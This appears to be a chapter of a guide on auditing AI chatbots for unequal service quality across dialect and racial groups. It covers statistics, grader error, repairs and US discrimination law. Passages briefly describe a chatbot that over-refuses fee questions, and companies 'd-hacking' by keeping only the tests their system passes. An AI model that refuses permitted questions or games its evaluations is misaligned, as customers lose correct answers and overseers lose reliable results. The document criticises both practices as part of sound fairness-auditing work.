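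Lending studies have found that inferring people's race can lead to racial gaps being overstated or understated. Chen, Kallus and Mao (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, used mortgage applicants' locations to guess their race. Assigning applicants to groups with a probability cut-off generally overstated the gap, by an amount that varied strongly with the cut-off, while counting each person partly in each group tended to understate it. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) explains that partial counting gives a biased answer whenever outcomes still depend on race among people with the same proxy value, which is the situation that worries an investigator of discrimination. If Black applicants are less likely to get a loan than other applicants with the same proxy value, the method must understate the gap.

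A company that relies on guesses should try more than one method and compare the results. If one method shows a gap of 2 points and another shows 6, a gap probably exists, but the company shouldn't report either figure as its size. Labels from a few hundred volunteers can help show which method is more accurate.

### The privacy objection

To check whether it treats customers equally, a company may have to create a new list of them by race, religion or disability. Customers who came to ask about a refund did not agree to this. The list could be leaked or misused, or a government could demand it. If the company guesses these labels, revealing one can harm a customer even when the guess is wrong, as Basu and colleagues acknowledge.

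Supporters of measurement reply that a company that refuses to check for unequal service leaves the affected customers with the worse service, and that checking requires only totals. Basu and colleagues set a practical privacy standard, under which someone who broke into Airbnb's system should not be able to target people by race much more easily than they already could by looking at names and photos. Their design aims to prevent large-scale targeting but does not guarantee that nobody could work out one person's race label.

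That reply is convincing for a temporary sample of blurred scores, but it doesn't justify adding an estimated race to every customer's permanent profile, or running a dialect detector on every message and storing the result with the customer's name. It is also weaker for traits that people often have good reason to hide, such as sexual orientation or immigration status, because even a small leak could be disastrous and guesses based on writing would be unreliable. For those traits, a company should use invented customers or volunteers, even though it will learn less about everyone else.

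## Running the tests and the monitoring

Once a company has chosen a measure and a set of groups, it needs answers to compare. It can rerun customers' real questions under different names, ask the chatbot prepared questions, or grade the answers customers received.

A hypothetical American bank has a chatbot that handles 200,000 chats a month about overdrafts, payments and lost cards. About 10,000 of those chats are in African American English. The bank wants to know whether these customers get correct answers as often as its other customers do.

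### Re-answering real questions under different names

Eloundou and colleagues developed this kind of counterfactual test at OpenAI in 2024, using messages that people had sent to ChatGPT. To copy it, the bank would take five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of customers' first messages. Remove personal details, and leave out messages that reveal the writer's race or sex.
2. Choose names typical of each group. OpenAI used 30 names to compare men and women, and 320 to compare combinations of race and gender.
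3. Put a name where the chatbot would normally find one, such as the customer's profile, and generate a new answer. Repeat this with names from each group.
4. Have an AI grader score the answers without knowing which name produced which.
5. Compare the average scores, and have people grade some of the same answers to check the grader.

OpenAI had GPT-4o grade answers from GPT-4o mini, then its most widely used model, on nine qualities, including accuracy, completeness and clarity. The researchers found no statistically significant difference by gender or race.

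A chatbot often gives different answers to the same question, so a single pair of answers can't show whether it stereotypes users. When a user asked for projects for "ECE", ChatGPT sometimes suggested activities for early childhood education and sometimes electronics projects. If Ashley gets the first answer and Brian the second, the cause could be a stereotype or chance. The researchers therefore counted how often pairs of answers matched the stereotype and subtracted how often they reversed it.

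When the researchers told the grader which answer had gone to which group, it labelled almost any difference a harmful stereotype, and often did the same after they swapped the groups. Hiding the groups reduced this problem. The grader's stereotype ratings then correlated well with people's for gender (0.86), less well for comparisons of Black and white names (0.67) and poorly for Hispanic and white names (0.34). Graders from other companies were generally no better, although Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model reached 0.69 on the Hispanic comparison. These figures concern stereotypes, so they don't show how well GPT-4o judges accuracy.

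The test changes only the name, so it misses differences in how groups write and what they ask about. OpenAI acknowledges that not everyone shares their name, and ChatGPT had access to it in only about 15 percent of chats at the time. The researchers also used only first messages, because a different first answer might have led the user to write a different second message. The test therefore doesn't cover later exchanges, such as a bank customer's fifth message after two misunderstandings.

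OpenAI still uses a version of the method. Its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), a summary of the model's safety tests, describes conversations in which a user gives a name and then makes a request, such as for a fairytale. The company chose more than 600 requests that had produced a lot of bias in GPT-4o mini. The new model did about as well as its two predecessors or slightly better. But this version of the test compares only male and female names, and it grades responses for stereotypes, not accuracy, so it reveals less about quality gaps than the 2024 study did.

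### Putting prepared questions to the chatbot

An outside auditor has no customer chats to replay but can still ask questions. Harvey and colleagues set out five steps for doing so, which they tried on Amazon's Rufus:

1. **Choose a chatbot and a way to reach it.** They typed questions into the Amazon app from a new account and cleared the chat history after each one.
2. **Collect realistic questions.** They used questions that Amazon had suggested to shoppers or said that shoppers were asking.
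3. **Rewrite the questions.** A program called Multi-VALUE, which applies grammatical rules documented by linguists, turned them into five dialects. The researchers also made versions without capital letters, without punctuation and with typing errors, for a total of 720 prompts.
4. **Collect the answers and define a good one.** For a question about a product, Rufus had to point to relevant text on the product's page. It gave the same answer whenever they repeated a prompt, so they asked each one only once.
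5. **Grade and compare.** They marked by hand whether each answer was incorrect, and whether Rufus asked for clarification or said it lacked information.

Rufus failed on 25 of 36 product questions (69 percent) that left out the verb "to be", but on only 6 of 108 (6 percent) that included it. The prompts were rewordings of a much smaller set of questions, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of unrelated questions, but so large a difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

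Leaving out the verb "to be" does not explain all of the errors, because Rufus also gave significantly more incorrect answers in Indian English, where that omission is not common. Typing errors made its answers worse, especially in the less prestigious dialects.

Rewriting is the step most likely to spoil an audit. Harvey and colleagues examined a dataset, used in earlier research, in which crowdworkers had rewritten African American English tweets in standard English. The workers often made the tweets more formal or removed swear words. In more than 10 percent of pairs, the original contained more swearing than the rewritten version, so a model that responded badly to the original might have been reacting to the swearing rather than the dialect. The Multi-VALUE software left many of the Chicano English prompts unchanged and altered some Appalachian ones so heavily that the researchers replaced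 them. The bank should pay speakers of each dialect to write its questions, or at least to check them.

Harvey and colleagues also tried a shortcut for auditors who can't send thousands of questions by hand. They built an imitation of Rufus from GPT-4o mini and instructions that someone had posted online as Rufus's own. The imitation matched the real chatbot more than 90 percent of the time in whether it expressed uncertainty. But it had no access to Amazon's product data, so the researchers could not use it to test correctness. The bank can query its own chatbot automatically, so it doesn't need a copy.

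### Grading live chats

Prepared tests are poor at reproducing how real customers behave, such as sending half a sentence, changing their minds and coming back the next day. In a document on GPT-5.1, OpenAI explains that live measurements can show how common a problem is and detect changes in users' behaviour, while its offline tests focus on conversations close to the worst case.

Companies have little official guidance on live monitoring. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a review for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), draws on 87 papers and three workshops. Workshop participants complained that they had no trusted standards and often did not know what to monitor or how. The researchers sort monitoring into six categories, including functionality, security and compliance. None is specifically about differences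 between users, although one participant asked how to tell whether some groups are harmed more than others. The review lists problems and open questions, such as how often to monitor, but does not give the bank a sample size or a maximum acceptable gap.

The bank could proceed as follows:

1. Draw a separate random sample from each group, with no more than one chat per customer.
2. Remove names, account numbers and other personal details.
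3. Have an AI grader compare each answer with the bank's own rules and fees, without seeing the group label.
4. Have staff grade some of the same chats from each group again.
5. Release only totals, and withhold any total that covers very few people.

Separate samples matter because a random sample of 3,540 chats from the whole month would include only about 177 in African American English. Limiting each customer to one chat prevents one confused person's 20 chats from counting as 20 independent pieces of evidence.

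Removing personal details and releasing only totals protects customers but makes the results less detailed. Rao and colleagues quote the developers of Clio, Anthropic's tool for studying how people use Claude, who call this a "privacy vs. granularity trade-off". If the bank divided its 10,000 chats in African American English by ten topics, four weeks and six age bands, each of the 240 combinations would contain about 42 chats on average. Under a rule against releasing totals for fewer than 50 chats, the bank would have to withhold many of the results.

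### How many chats to grade

The number of chats needed from each group depends mainly on the size of the gap the bank wants to detect:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two groups' accuracy rates. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5 percent, so the test raises a false alarm 5 percent of the time when there is no gap. The 0.84 sets the power at 80 percent, so the test detects a gap of the chosen size 80 percent of the time.

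For accuracies of 90 and 87 percent, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.1131) ÷ 0.0009, or about 1,770 chats per group. The last column of the table is based on an assumed grading time of three minutes per chat by hand.

| Accuracy in the two groups | Chats per group | Hours to grade both groups by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 80% | 200 | 20 |
| 90% and 85% | 680 | 68 |
| 90% and 87% | 1,770 | 177 |
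| 90% and 89% | 14,700 | 1,470 |

Detecting a one-point gap takes more chats in African American English than the bank receives in a month. The bank could combine two months of these chats, or grade all 10,000 from one month and compensate by grading about 30,500 chats from other customers. Either option would be practical only with an AI grader.

A result that is not statistically significant does not show that the service is equal. With 200 chats per group, the bank would miss a real gap between 90 and 87 percent about 84 percent of the time. A company that reports no significant gap should also state how large a gap it could have detected.

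### False alarms from many comparisons

Suppose the bank compares six groups with its other customers on each of ten topics every month. If the chatbot treats everyone equally, sixty comparisons at the 5 percent level will still produce about three false alarms a month.

Two common corrections use the *p-value*, the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no real gap. The *Bonferroni* correction divides 5 percent by the number of comparisons, so the bank would flag a result only if its p-value were below 0.05 ÷ 60, or about 0.0008. This keeps the chance of any false alarms in a month to at most 5 percent, but the bank would need about 3,950 chats per group instead of 1,770 to detect the 3-point gap. Eloundou and colleagues used this correction when they searched for many possible differences between answers.

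The *Benjamini–Hochberg* procedure, which Harvey and colleagues used, is less strict. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each a limit of 0.05 × its rank ÷ 60. The bank finds the largest p-value that is within its limit, then flags that result and every result with a smaller p-value. In the invented results below, the other 55 p-values are above 0.05.

| Rank | p-value | Benjamini–Hochberg limit | Flagged without correction | Flagged by Benjamini–Hochberg | Flagged by Bonferroni |
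|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0002 | 0.0008 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.0011 | 0.0017 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3 | 0.0020 | 0.0025 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 4 | 0.0120 | 0.0033 | Yes | No | No |
| 5 | 0.0300 | 0.0042 | Yes | No | No |

If the comparisons are independent, false alarms will make up no more than 5 percent of the flagged results on average. That suits monthly monitoring, where a false alarm takes some staff time but a missed gap may harm customers for months. The bank can also retest every uncorrected alarm on a fresh sample. Of three false alarms a month, an average of 0.15 would recur, or about one every seven months.

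Very large samples make even trivial differences statistically significant. Across 100,000 messages, OpenAI's grader rated the answer given to a user with a female name as simpler in 52.1 percent of pairs, where 50 percent would mean no difference. Eloundou and colleagues caution that people may not notice such differences.

### When the grader creates the gap

An AI grader can make equal service look unequal. Suppose the bank's chatbot is right 90 percent of the time for everyone. The grader passes 97 percent of correct answers to questions in standard English but only 93 percent of correct answers to questions in African American English, perhaps because it misreads some of the questions. It also passes 10 percent of incorrect answers in each group.

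- Standard English: 0.90 × 97 + 0.10 × 10 = 88.3 percent pass.
- African American English: 0.90 × 93 + 0.10 × 10 = 84.7 percent pass.

The bank would see a gap of 3.6 points that does not exist. Grading more chats would only make it more confident in the wrong result.

The same kind of error can hide a real gap. If accuracy in African American English were actually 87 percent, and the grader passed 97 percent of correct answers and 30 percent of incorrect ones, the pass rate would again be about 88.3 percent, and the two groups would appear to get equal service.

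To correct for these errors, the bank has to measure them separately for each group. Staff grade a random sample of the same chats, and the bank then calculates:

true accuracy = (pass rate − share of wrong answers passed) ÷ (share of correct answers passed − share of wrong answers passed)

For African American English in the first example, this gives (0.847 − 0.10) ÷ (0.93 − 0.10) = 0.90. Staff would have to check about 510 chats per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between 97 and 93 percent. They should understand the dialect, or they may make the same mistakes as the grader.

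This correction assumes that staff know the right answer. Rao and colleagues report that a lack of reliable reference answers is a common obstacle in live monitoring. A bank can look up an overdraft fee, but it may have no agreed answer about which savings account suits a customer. Errors in the group labels can also distort the result, even with a perfect grader.

### Tests that pass a discriminatory system

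Zollo and colleagues present four case studies in which a reasonable-looking test gives the wrong impression of a system. They intended the studies as illustrations, not realistic simulations.

The résumé experiment shows that a convenient score can hide unequal quality. The researchers rated each summary by ROUGE, a standard measure of how many words a summary shares with a reference summary. Every model's scores differed by no more than 0.02 across racial groups, and Llama-2-7B had the highest average. An employer could have chosen it and claimed that no fairer model was as good, although its summaries led to the 5-point gap in interview rates. Another model summarized the same résumé under two names. The summary for "Diego Hernandez" got a higher ROUGE score than the one for "John Harris", but only Harris got the interview. Harris's summary was longer and more positive. Comparing length,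 tone and mentions of relevant qualities would have revealed the problem.

The other three case studies concern offensive output, but similar problems could affect tests of accuracy.

- **The choice of test questions.** Seven models each wrote 1,000 questions meant to provoke insults against women, and the researchers put them to four chatbots. Llama3-8B did worst overall. A company that used only the questions written by Mistral-7B would have concluded that it was the best of the four.
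- **The length of the conversation.** Gemma-2-9B seemed less biased against gay people than the smaller Gemma-2-2B when the provocative question came first. The order reversed when the question followed a conversation about mathematics or health.
- **The user's settings.** An image generator produced similarly unsexualised pictures of women of four ethnic groups at a low value of one setting. At higher values, its pictures of Latina women became much more sexualised, while the others changed little.

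A company can exploit this instability, deliberately or not, by trying several tests and keeping the one its system passes. Zollo and colleagues call this "d-hacking", short for discrimination hacking. The bank can guard against it by writing down its questions, measures and thresholds before testing, and by keeping the results of every test it runs. An outside reviewer should ask for the abandoned tests as well as the final one.

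### Updates, memory and personalisation

A new model can improve average service while making it worse for a minority of customers. Suppose the bank keeps a permanent set of 1,000 questions, each written in both standard English and African American English. An update raises accuracy from 90 to 94 percent in standard English but lowers it from 88 to 85 percent in African American English. Because only 5 percent of chats are in African American English, overall accuracy rises from 89.9 to about 93.6 percent, and the update looks like a success.

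Putting the same questions to both versions also makes the test more sensitive. If the update turned 60 right answers in African American English into wrong ones and 30 wrong answers into right ones, a split this uneven would occur by chance about 1 time in 500. If the bank had used a different set of 1,000 questions for each version, the same 3-point fall would have been barely statistically significant.

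Real conversations can supplement the permanent questions. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI took de-identified conversations with an earlier model, had the new model rewrite the last reply, and labelled the results automatically. OpenAI was looking for prohibited content and deception, but the bank could use the same method to compare groups. Unlike the 2024 name test, this method covers messages from later in a conversation. However, the earlier replies still come from the old model, and a customer might never have reached that point with the new model. OpenAI also warns that the original context is hard to reconstruct faithfully. In its earlier research, the method could predict whether a problem would become much more common, but detecting a 3-point change in a gap is far harder.

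Memory makes a chatbot harder to test because its answer may depend on what a customer wrote weeks ago. Harvey and colleagues cleared the chat history after every question. This isolates the effect of the wording but shows only how Rufus answers a new user. A customer who has often written in dialect might get a different answer, even to a question in standard English.

How the chatbot stores information can also affect how often it gives stereotyped answers. OpenAI gave ChatGPT the same names through its memory feature and through a profile that users write themselves. Stereotyped answers were about twice as common with the memory feature, although the same tasks tended to produce them with both methods. The bank should therefore run its permanent questions on accounts with an empty memory and accounts with realistic stored details, and repeat them with the settings customers use most, such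 as short answers.

Live monitoring automatically includes the effects of memory, as long as the bank records the user's settings and the version that gave each answer.

### A schedule for a small and a large company

*Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) argues that nobody can define fair outcomes in advance for a system with so many uses, but that its providers and deployers can each follow set procedures. Which procedures are feasible depends on the number of chats as well as the budget.

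An online shop with 3,000 chats a month, 5 percent of them in a particular dialect, would need almost a year to collect the 1,770 chats in that dialect required to detect a 3-point gap. Its supplier would probably have changed the model by then. The shop should therefore rely mainly on prepared questions and on results from its supplier. Two hundred questions are too few to detect a 3-point gap, but they would expose a fault like the one in Rufus.

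| When | Shop with 3,000 chats a month | Bank with 200,000 chats a month |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch and at every change of model or instructions | Staff mark answers to 200 questions in three varieties of English | Run 1,000 questions in each variety, a name test, and recent chats on the new version |
| Every week | Nothing | Compare refusals and evasions by group and version |
| Every month | Staff read 50 chats that ended in a refusal or a repeated question | Grade 1,770 chats from each group, and correct for multiple comparisons |
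| Every quarter | Nothing | Staff check the AI grader on 510 chats from each group, and again whenever the grader changes |
| Every year | Grade 200 chats from each of two groups, and ask the supplier for its results by group | Recruit real people for a task test, and have an outsider review the methods and results |

If staff need one minute to mark a prepared answer and three minutes to read a chat, the shop's schedule takes about 90 hours in a year with four chatbot changes. The quarterly check of the bank's grader takes about 25 hours for each group.

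The bank's monthly sample is large enough to compare the groups overall, but it contains only about 177 chats per group on each of ten topics, which is too few to detect even a ten-point gap reliably. The bank should use the results for individual topics to decide which chats to read next and where to collect a larger sample.

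## What to do when a gap appears

The American bank from the previous section has found that its chatbot answers correctly in 90 percent of standard English chats and 87 percent of African American English chats. It has to judge how much harm the gap causes, find out why it exists, and close it without creating a new legal problem.

### Confirming the gap and judging the harm

With 1,770 chats from each group, a measured gap of 3 points is compatible with a true gap of about 0.9 to 5.1 points. If the bank found the gap by looking through many comparisons, the figure is probably too high, because the largest of many results is usually partly due to luck. The bank should grade a fresh sample of the same size from the same version of the chatbot. If the gap in that sample is also 3 points, combining the two samples narrows the range to between 1.5 and 4.5 points.

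At 10,000 chats a month, a 3-point gap means about 300 extra wrong answers. Suppose staff estimate that 240 of them waste a few minutes, 50 lead to a $30 overdraft fee, and 10 delay a customer's report of a stolen debit card. The fees total $1,500, and the delayed reports could cost customers up to another $4,500, because federal rules can raise a customer's liability from $50 to $500 if the customer waits more than two business days to report the theft.

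The bank doesn't need to know the cause to deal with those ten errors. It can send all questions about lost and stolen cards to staff the same day, whoever asks them. The bank has time to diagnose the other errors.

### Finding the cause

When a customer asks a question, software searches the bank's documents for relevant passages, a step called *retrieval*. The software then adds stored details about the customer and passes everything to the language model. A safety filter may block the question or the answer. A gap can arise at any of these stages, so to find the source, the bank reruns its 1,000 permanent questions, changing one component each time. The results below are invented.

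| Change | Correct in standard English | Correct in African American English | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 870 | 30 |
| Every user has the same name | 901 | 871 | 30 |
| Stored profile removed | 898 | 869 | 29 |
| Safety filter switched off | 902 | 878 | 24 |
| Correct document supplied by hand | 930 | 918 | 12 |
| Question rewritten in standard English | 900 | 897 | 3 |

The last column matters most, because some changes help everyone. Supplying the right document removes 18 of the 30 extra errors, so retrieval is probably the main cause. The filter may account for another six, but a change that small could be due to chance, so the bank should repeat that test with more questions. Names and profiles have no visible effect. Rewriting the question removes nearly all the extra errors because it helps the search, the filter and the model at once. The effects of the separate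 changes can overlap in this way, so they need not add up to 30.

To isolate the model's effect, the bank can supply the right document and switch off the filter in the same run. Any remaining difference comes from the model. It may have misread the question, or it may have read it correctly but responded differently because of who seemed to be writing. Asking the model to restate each question in its own words helps to distinguish these explanations. If the restatement is correct and the answer is still worse, the bank can rule out misreading.

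### Matching the repair to the cause

| Cause | Repair | Main drawback | Can the bank do it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval finds the wrong document | Search with both the original and a rewritten question; add customers' own phrases to the index | Rewriting can change the meaning | Yes |
| The model misreads the language | Rewriting, or further training on examples from real speakers | Training can make other answers worse, and its effect may disappear with the next model | Rewriting, yes; training, only if the developer offers it |
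| The safety filter blocks too much | Adjust the filter for everyone | More harmful requests may get through | Only for its own filter, not for refusals trained into the model |
| The model reacts to names | Withhold names from the model | Less personal replies | Yes |
| The stored profile distorts answers | Send only the details that the question requires | Can remove useful settings, such as a disabled customer's request for short answers | Yes |
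| Unknown, or too dangerous to leave | Send the topic to staff | Cost and waiting time | Yes |

The fluency experiment by Zhou and colleagues somewhat supports rewriting, and they cite earlier research in which typing errors substantially reduced the accuracy of search systems. But they did not test dialects, and rewriting a dialect can change its meaning. In African American English, "I been paid that bill", with the stress on "been", means that the customer paid it long ago. A careless rewrite, "I have been paid for that bill", reverses who paid whom. Searching with both versions limits the damage, and the model should still receive the original when it writes the answer.

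Sending questions to staff can also create a new gap. If the chatbot passes on only the questions it can't interpret well, customers who write in dialect will wait longer than others. The bank would then have to compare waiting times as well as accuracy.

The bank can make most of these repairs without the model's developer, but it depends on the developer for information and for time. Its contract should therefore secure:

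- permission to test the model for differences between groups and to share the results with an auditor or regulator;
- a version number for every answer, and notice before the model changes;
- a period in which the old and new versions are both available, so that the bank can compare them;
- the developer's own test results by group;
- a deadline for responding to a reported gap, and a right to leave without penalty if the developer doesn't meet it.

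A small shop has little power to negotiate such terms and may have to choose a supplier that already offers them.

### Repairs that use race

If the bank guessed customers' race from their surnames and addresses and gave a better model only to those it took to be Black, it would be treating customers differently because of race, even though it meant to help. New Haven faced the same objection in *Ricci v. DeStefano* after it discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam.

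In that case, the U.S. Supreme Court held that an employer may act on race to avoid disparate-impact liability only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would be liable if it did not act. A large statistical disparity alone falls far short of this standard. The Court rejected the firefighters' arguments that an employer could never act on race for this purpose, or could do so only if it was actually breaking the law. It also rejected the city's argument that a good-faith belief was enough.

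This standard applies only to actions that themselves discriminate by race. The Court said employment law does not stop an employer from considering, before it uses a test, how to design it to be fair to people of every race. A bank that chooses a fairer chatbot before launch is in a similar position.

Repairs after launch are more disputed. *Affirmative Algorithms* (2020) notes that some read *Ricci* as forbidding corrections to an algorithm already in use, but gives reasons to doubt that reading. The firefighters in *Ricci* had spent months preparing for a single examination and expected its results to count, whereas developers can revise an algorithm repeatedly. The case for allowing repairs is even stronger for a chatbot, because no customer has earned answers that others cannot get.

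The Supreme Court's 2023 decision against race-conscious college admissions, *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*, raises a similar worry. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) responds that a developer who compares the racial effects of several models makes no decision about any individual because of race. The paper accepts that training a model to equalise results between groups may raise legal concerns. The federal government takes a less generous view. In the Colorado case, the Justice Department objected even to a duty to prevent unintended disparities.

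Rewriting every customer's questions avoids most of this risk, because the bank doesn't sort customers into groups. Rewriting only messages that software identifies as African American English would be riskier, because a court could treat the dialect as a proxy for race. It would also miss customers whose dialect the software failed to identify.

Lenders have often kept data on race away from the people who build their models. In *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 lawyers, engineers, regulators and outside specialists about how this works. One engineer said that model builders learned only that they had to change a model, and could not see the analysis they needed to work out how. Another lender gives its builders an automatic estimate of bias but limits how often they can run it, because enough runs would indirectly reveal the demographic data. A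 chatbot team can avoid much of this difficulty, because engineers fixing the chatbot's search need the questions that failed, with personal details removed, but don't need to know any customer's race.

### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

Several fixes may work, and the bank has to compare them and choose one. That comparison also matters in court, where a claimant can win by showing a less discriminatory alternative.

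Black, Koepke and colleagues start from what computer scientists call *model multiplicity*: models with the same overall accuracy can make their mistakes on different people. With 500 users in each of two groups, one model might fail 50 in each. Another might fail 20 in one group and 80 in the other. Both are 90 percent accurate, but the second has a gap of 12 points. A search for an alternative can be written as:

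choose the version *h* with the smallest gap *D*(*h*), provided that *A*(*h*) ≥ *A*(*h*₀) − *ε*

Here *A* is overall accuracy, *h*₀ is the current version, and *ε* is the loss of accuracy that the company will tolerate.

For simple lending models, a lender can sometimes prove whether a less discriminatory alternative exists. *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024) presents a method that either returns such a model or proves that none exists within a given class. The lender first sets firm limits on error rates, such as the share of good borrowers the model may wrongly reject. The proof works for linear models, which add up weighted facts about an applicant, but nobody can search every possible version of a large language model this way.

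The bank can instead compare a limited set of complete systems, such as the 48 combinations of three models, four sets of instructions and four search methods. This resembles the "horizontal" search in *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025), which compares different families of models instead of retraining one many times. The approach suits a company that cannot retrain its models.

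The combination that scores best will look better than it is. On 1,000 paired questions, a measured gap is typically off by about 1 point in either direction. If all 48 combinations had a true gap of 3 points and their errors were independent, the best would show a gap of only about 0.8 points by luck. For this reason, Black, Koepke and colleagues insist on testing any improvement on data not used in the search. The bank should test the two or three best combinations on a new set of questions.

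*Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) offers a rule for when to stop searching, which addresses critics' objection that a company could always try one more model. Under this rule, a company should continue only while the expected benefit of the next model exceeds the cost of producing it. Suppose the bank values each wrong answer avoided at $20 and expects to keep the new system for six months. Narrowing the gap by one point avoids 100 wrong answers a month, which is worth $12,000 over the six months. If testing a combination costs $600, the bank should continue only while it expects the next one to narrow the gap by more than 0.05 points.

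The bank cannot know that expected improvement, so Hays and colleagues calculate an upper limit for it from the models already tried. A company could show this limit to a court as evidence that it had searched enough. When Hays and colleagues retrained models on credit and housing data, the gain from each new model fell to hundredths of a percentage point after about 60 models, and in several cases after fewer than ten. The guarantee behind the limit assumes that the company draws its models at random from a fixed process, so it does not directly apply to 48 hand-picked combinations.

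The choice of the tolerance *ε* causes more conflict than the mathematics. The lenders in the interviews by Black, Bogen and colleagues ranged from those that accepted no loss of performance to those that compared thousands of models and chose the fairest within 1 or 2 percent of the best. One participant called the issue "the source of half of my misery in life". Others pointed out that some lenders let a model's performance slip by 2.5 or even 5 percent before they retrain it, yet reject a much smaller loss to reduce a disparity. The bank could base its tolerance on its own past behaviour. If it has kept ordinary updates that lowered accuracy by half a point, it has little basis for calling the same loss unacceptable when it reduces a disparity.

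Black, Koepke and colleagues want the law to require companies, which have the data and the models, to search before they use a system that has a disparate impact. This proposal would help claimants considerably, but it is not current law. The Upstart monitorship also suggests that a duty to search would not settle the argument about *ε*.

### Closing the gap by making answers worse

The bank could also reach equality by lowering accuracy in standard English to 87 percent, but that would produce 5,700 more wrong answers a month and help nobody. Philosophers call this *levelling down*. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) finds that it improves scores on many fairness measures, because they record only how performance is distributed between groups, not how well anyone is served. The paper proposes judging systems by the harm they do to people.

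Few companies would make their answers worse on purpose, but levelling down can happen by accident. If the bank instructs its chatbot to be more cautious, the chatbot may refuse most fee questions from everyone, and the gap in wrong answers will shrink. A limit on the size of the gap would not catch this. The bank should also set a minimum for each group, such as 90 percent of responses correct and complete, and count refusals as failures when the chatbot should have answered.

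The case for equality for its own sake is stronger where people compete. If a tutoring chatbot prepares pupils for an entrance examination with limited places, better help for some pupils reduces the chances of the rest. Withdrawing it until it works for everyone could then be defensible. Bank customers don't compete for correct answers about fees. Withdrawing the chatbot from stolen-card questions is justified instead because staff can answer them better.

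### Retesting and telling people

The bank needs more chats to confirm that the repair worked than it needed to find the gap. If both groups now get correct answers 90 percent of the time, it needs about 4,950 chats from each group to have an 80 percent chance of ruling out a remaining gap of 1.5 percentage points. It would need still more to allow for the AI grader's mistakes.

The two original samples contained about 460 wrong answers in African American English and 354 in standard English. In both groups, the bank should correct any that could still do harm and refund fees that resulted from them. Because the bank removed names before grading, a few authorised staff must be able to trace a chat back to its customer. If the chatbot gave other customers the same wrong answer about a fee, they should get refunds too, however they write.

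The developer needs to know which kinds of question fail, and the bank's board needs to know the size of the gap and the harm to customers. Whether a regulator must be told depends on the law. Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, for example, the provider of a high-risk system may have to report a serious incident.

### When looking creates evidence

A company that measures a gap creates a record that someone may later use against it. A lawyer told Black, Bogen and colleagues that testing without a legal requirement can add to a firm's legal risk. A record of a rejected alternative is especially awkward, because it may show that the company knew of a fairer system and chose not to use it. Legislators have tried several ways to reduce the legal risk of testing.

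Credit law already offers lenders **privileged self-testing**, which keeps test results from opponents if the lender corrects likely violations. Congress created this privilege in 1996, and the Federal Reserve Board noted at the time that the same Act created a parallel privilege for housing. CFPB's *§ 1002.15 Incentives for self-testing and self-correction* gives the detailed rule for lenders, which requires a correction reasonably likely to remedy the violation's cause and effect. The privilege covers the results, analysis and working papers, but not the test's existence, method, scope or dates.

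The privilege rewards repair, but it is narrow:

- The lender must design the test to check compliance with credit discrimination law. A test of customer satisfaction gets no protection, even if it happens to uncover discrimination.
- The lender loses the privilege if it voluntarily discloses results to the public or a government agency, or uses them in its own defence. It may still show them to an outside auditor.
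- The privilege does not apply in a suit brought only under state law.
- After a court finds a violation or the lender admits one, the results can help to determine the penalty.

The self-test privilege would not cover most of the bank's monitoring, because questions about lost cards are not about credit and the bank's live chats are existing records. The CFPB's 2026 rule adds further doubt. If unintended effects no longer violate the credit statute, a test for them may not count as a test of compliance, and the bank would have no violation to correct.

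**Safe harbours** protect a company that follows a set procedure. Colorado's repealed AI Act had one that, according to LexBlog, covered companies aligned with industry-standard risk management. Companies like the certainty, and several people interviewed by Black, Bogen and colleagues wanted regulators to give them a number to meet. But their study also shows how approved practice can become rigid. Many lenders still look for alternatives mainly by removing one input at a time, which several participants considered useless for complex models. One participant described a large gap between searching to satisfy a regulator and searching to find something better. A safe harbour that depended only on procedure would reward searching to satisfy the regulator.

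**Mandatory testing and reporting** keeps a company from being at a disadvantage because it alone looks for gaps. Lenders' experience supports this approach. Participants said that routine examinations by regulators drove their work far more than the threat of lawsuits did. A duty to report is weaker without a duty to test, because it may discourage companies from looking. Examinations also depend on who governs. Even before it changed its credit rule, the CFPB had said that it would no longer pursue bias cases based solely on statistics.

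The most promising arrangement would require companies to measure gaps in service quality, let regulators examine the results in confidence, and lower the penalties for companies that promptly repair a gap. Customers should keep the right to recover losses such as overdraft fees, because repairing the gap doesn't reimburse them.

### A record that a regulator can check

When a lender wants to use a model that has a disparate impact, it often prepares a memo for its regulator. According to Black, Bogen and colleagues, the memo describes the model, its variables and performance, the tests, any viable alternatives, and the reasons for adopting or rejecting them. They found that such documents are often used to defend a decision already made. A record is harder to misuse if it contains counts that others can recalculate and a target set before the repair. The bank could fit such a record on one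 page.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Chatbot version 12, with the model's version number and the date of its instructions |
| Metric | Share of answers that are correct and complete under the bank's published rules; unjustified refusals count as failures |
| Groups | Chats in African American English and in standard English, labelled by software and checked by speakers; race not recorded |
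| Sample | Two random samples of 1,770 chats from each group, one chat per customer |
| Result | 90.0 percent and 87.0 percent correct; gap of 3.0 points (95 percent range 1.5 to 4.5) |
| Harm | About 300 extra wrong answers a month, including 50 that led to fees and 10 that delayed reports of stolen cards |
| Cause | Mainly retrieval: supplying the right document cut the extra errors from 30 to 12 in 1,000 questions |
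| Target | At least 89.5 percent correct in each group, and a remaining gap below 1.5 points |
| Action | Search with original and rewritten questions for all users; staff answer all stolen-card questions; fees refunded |
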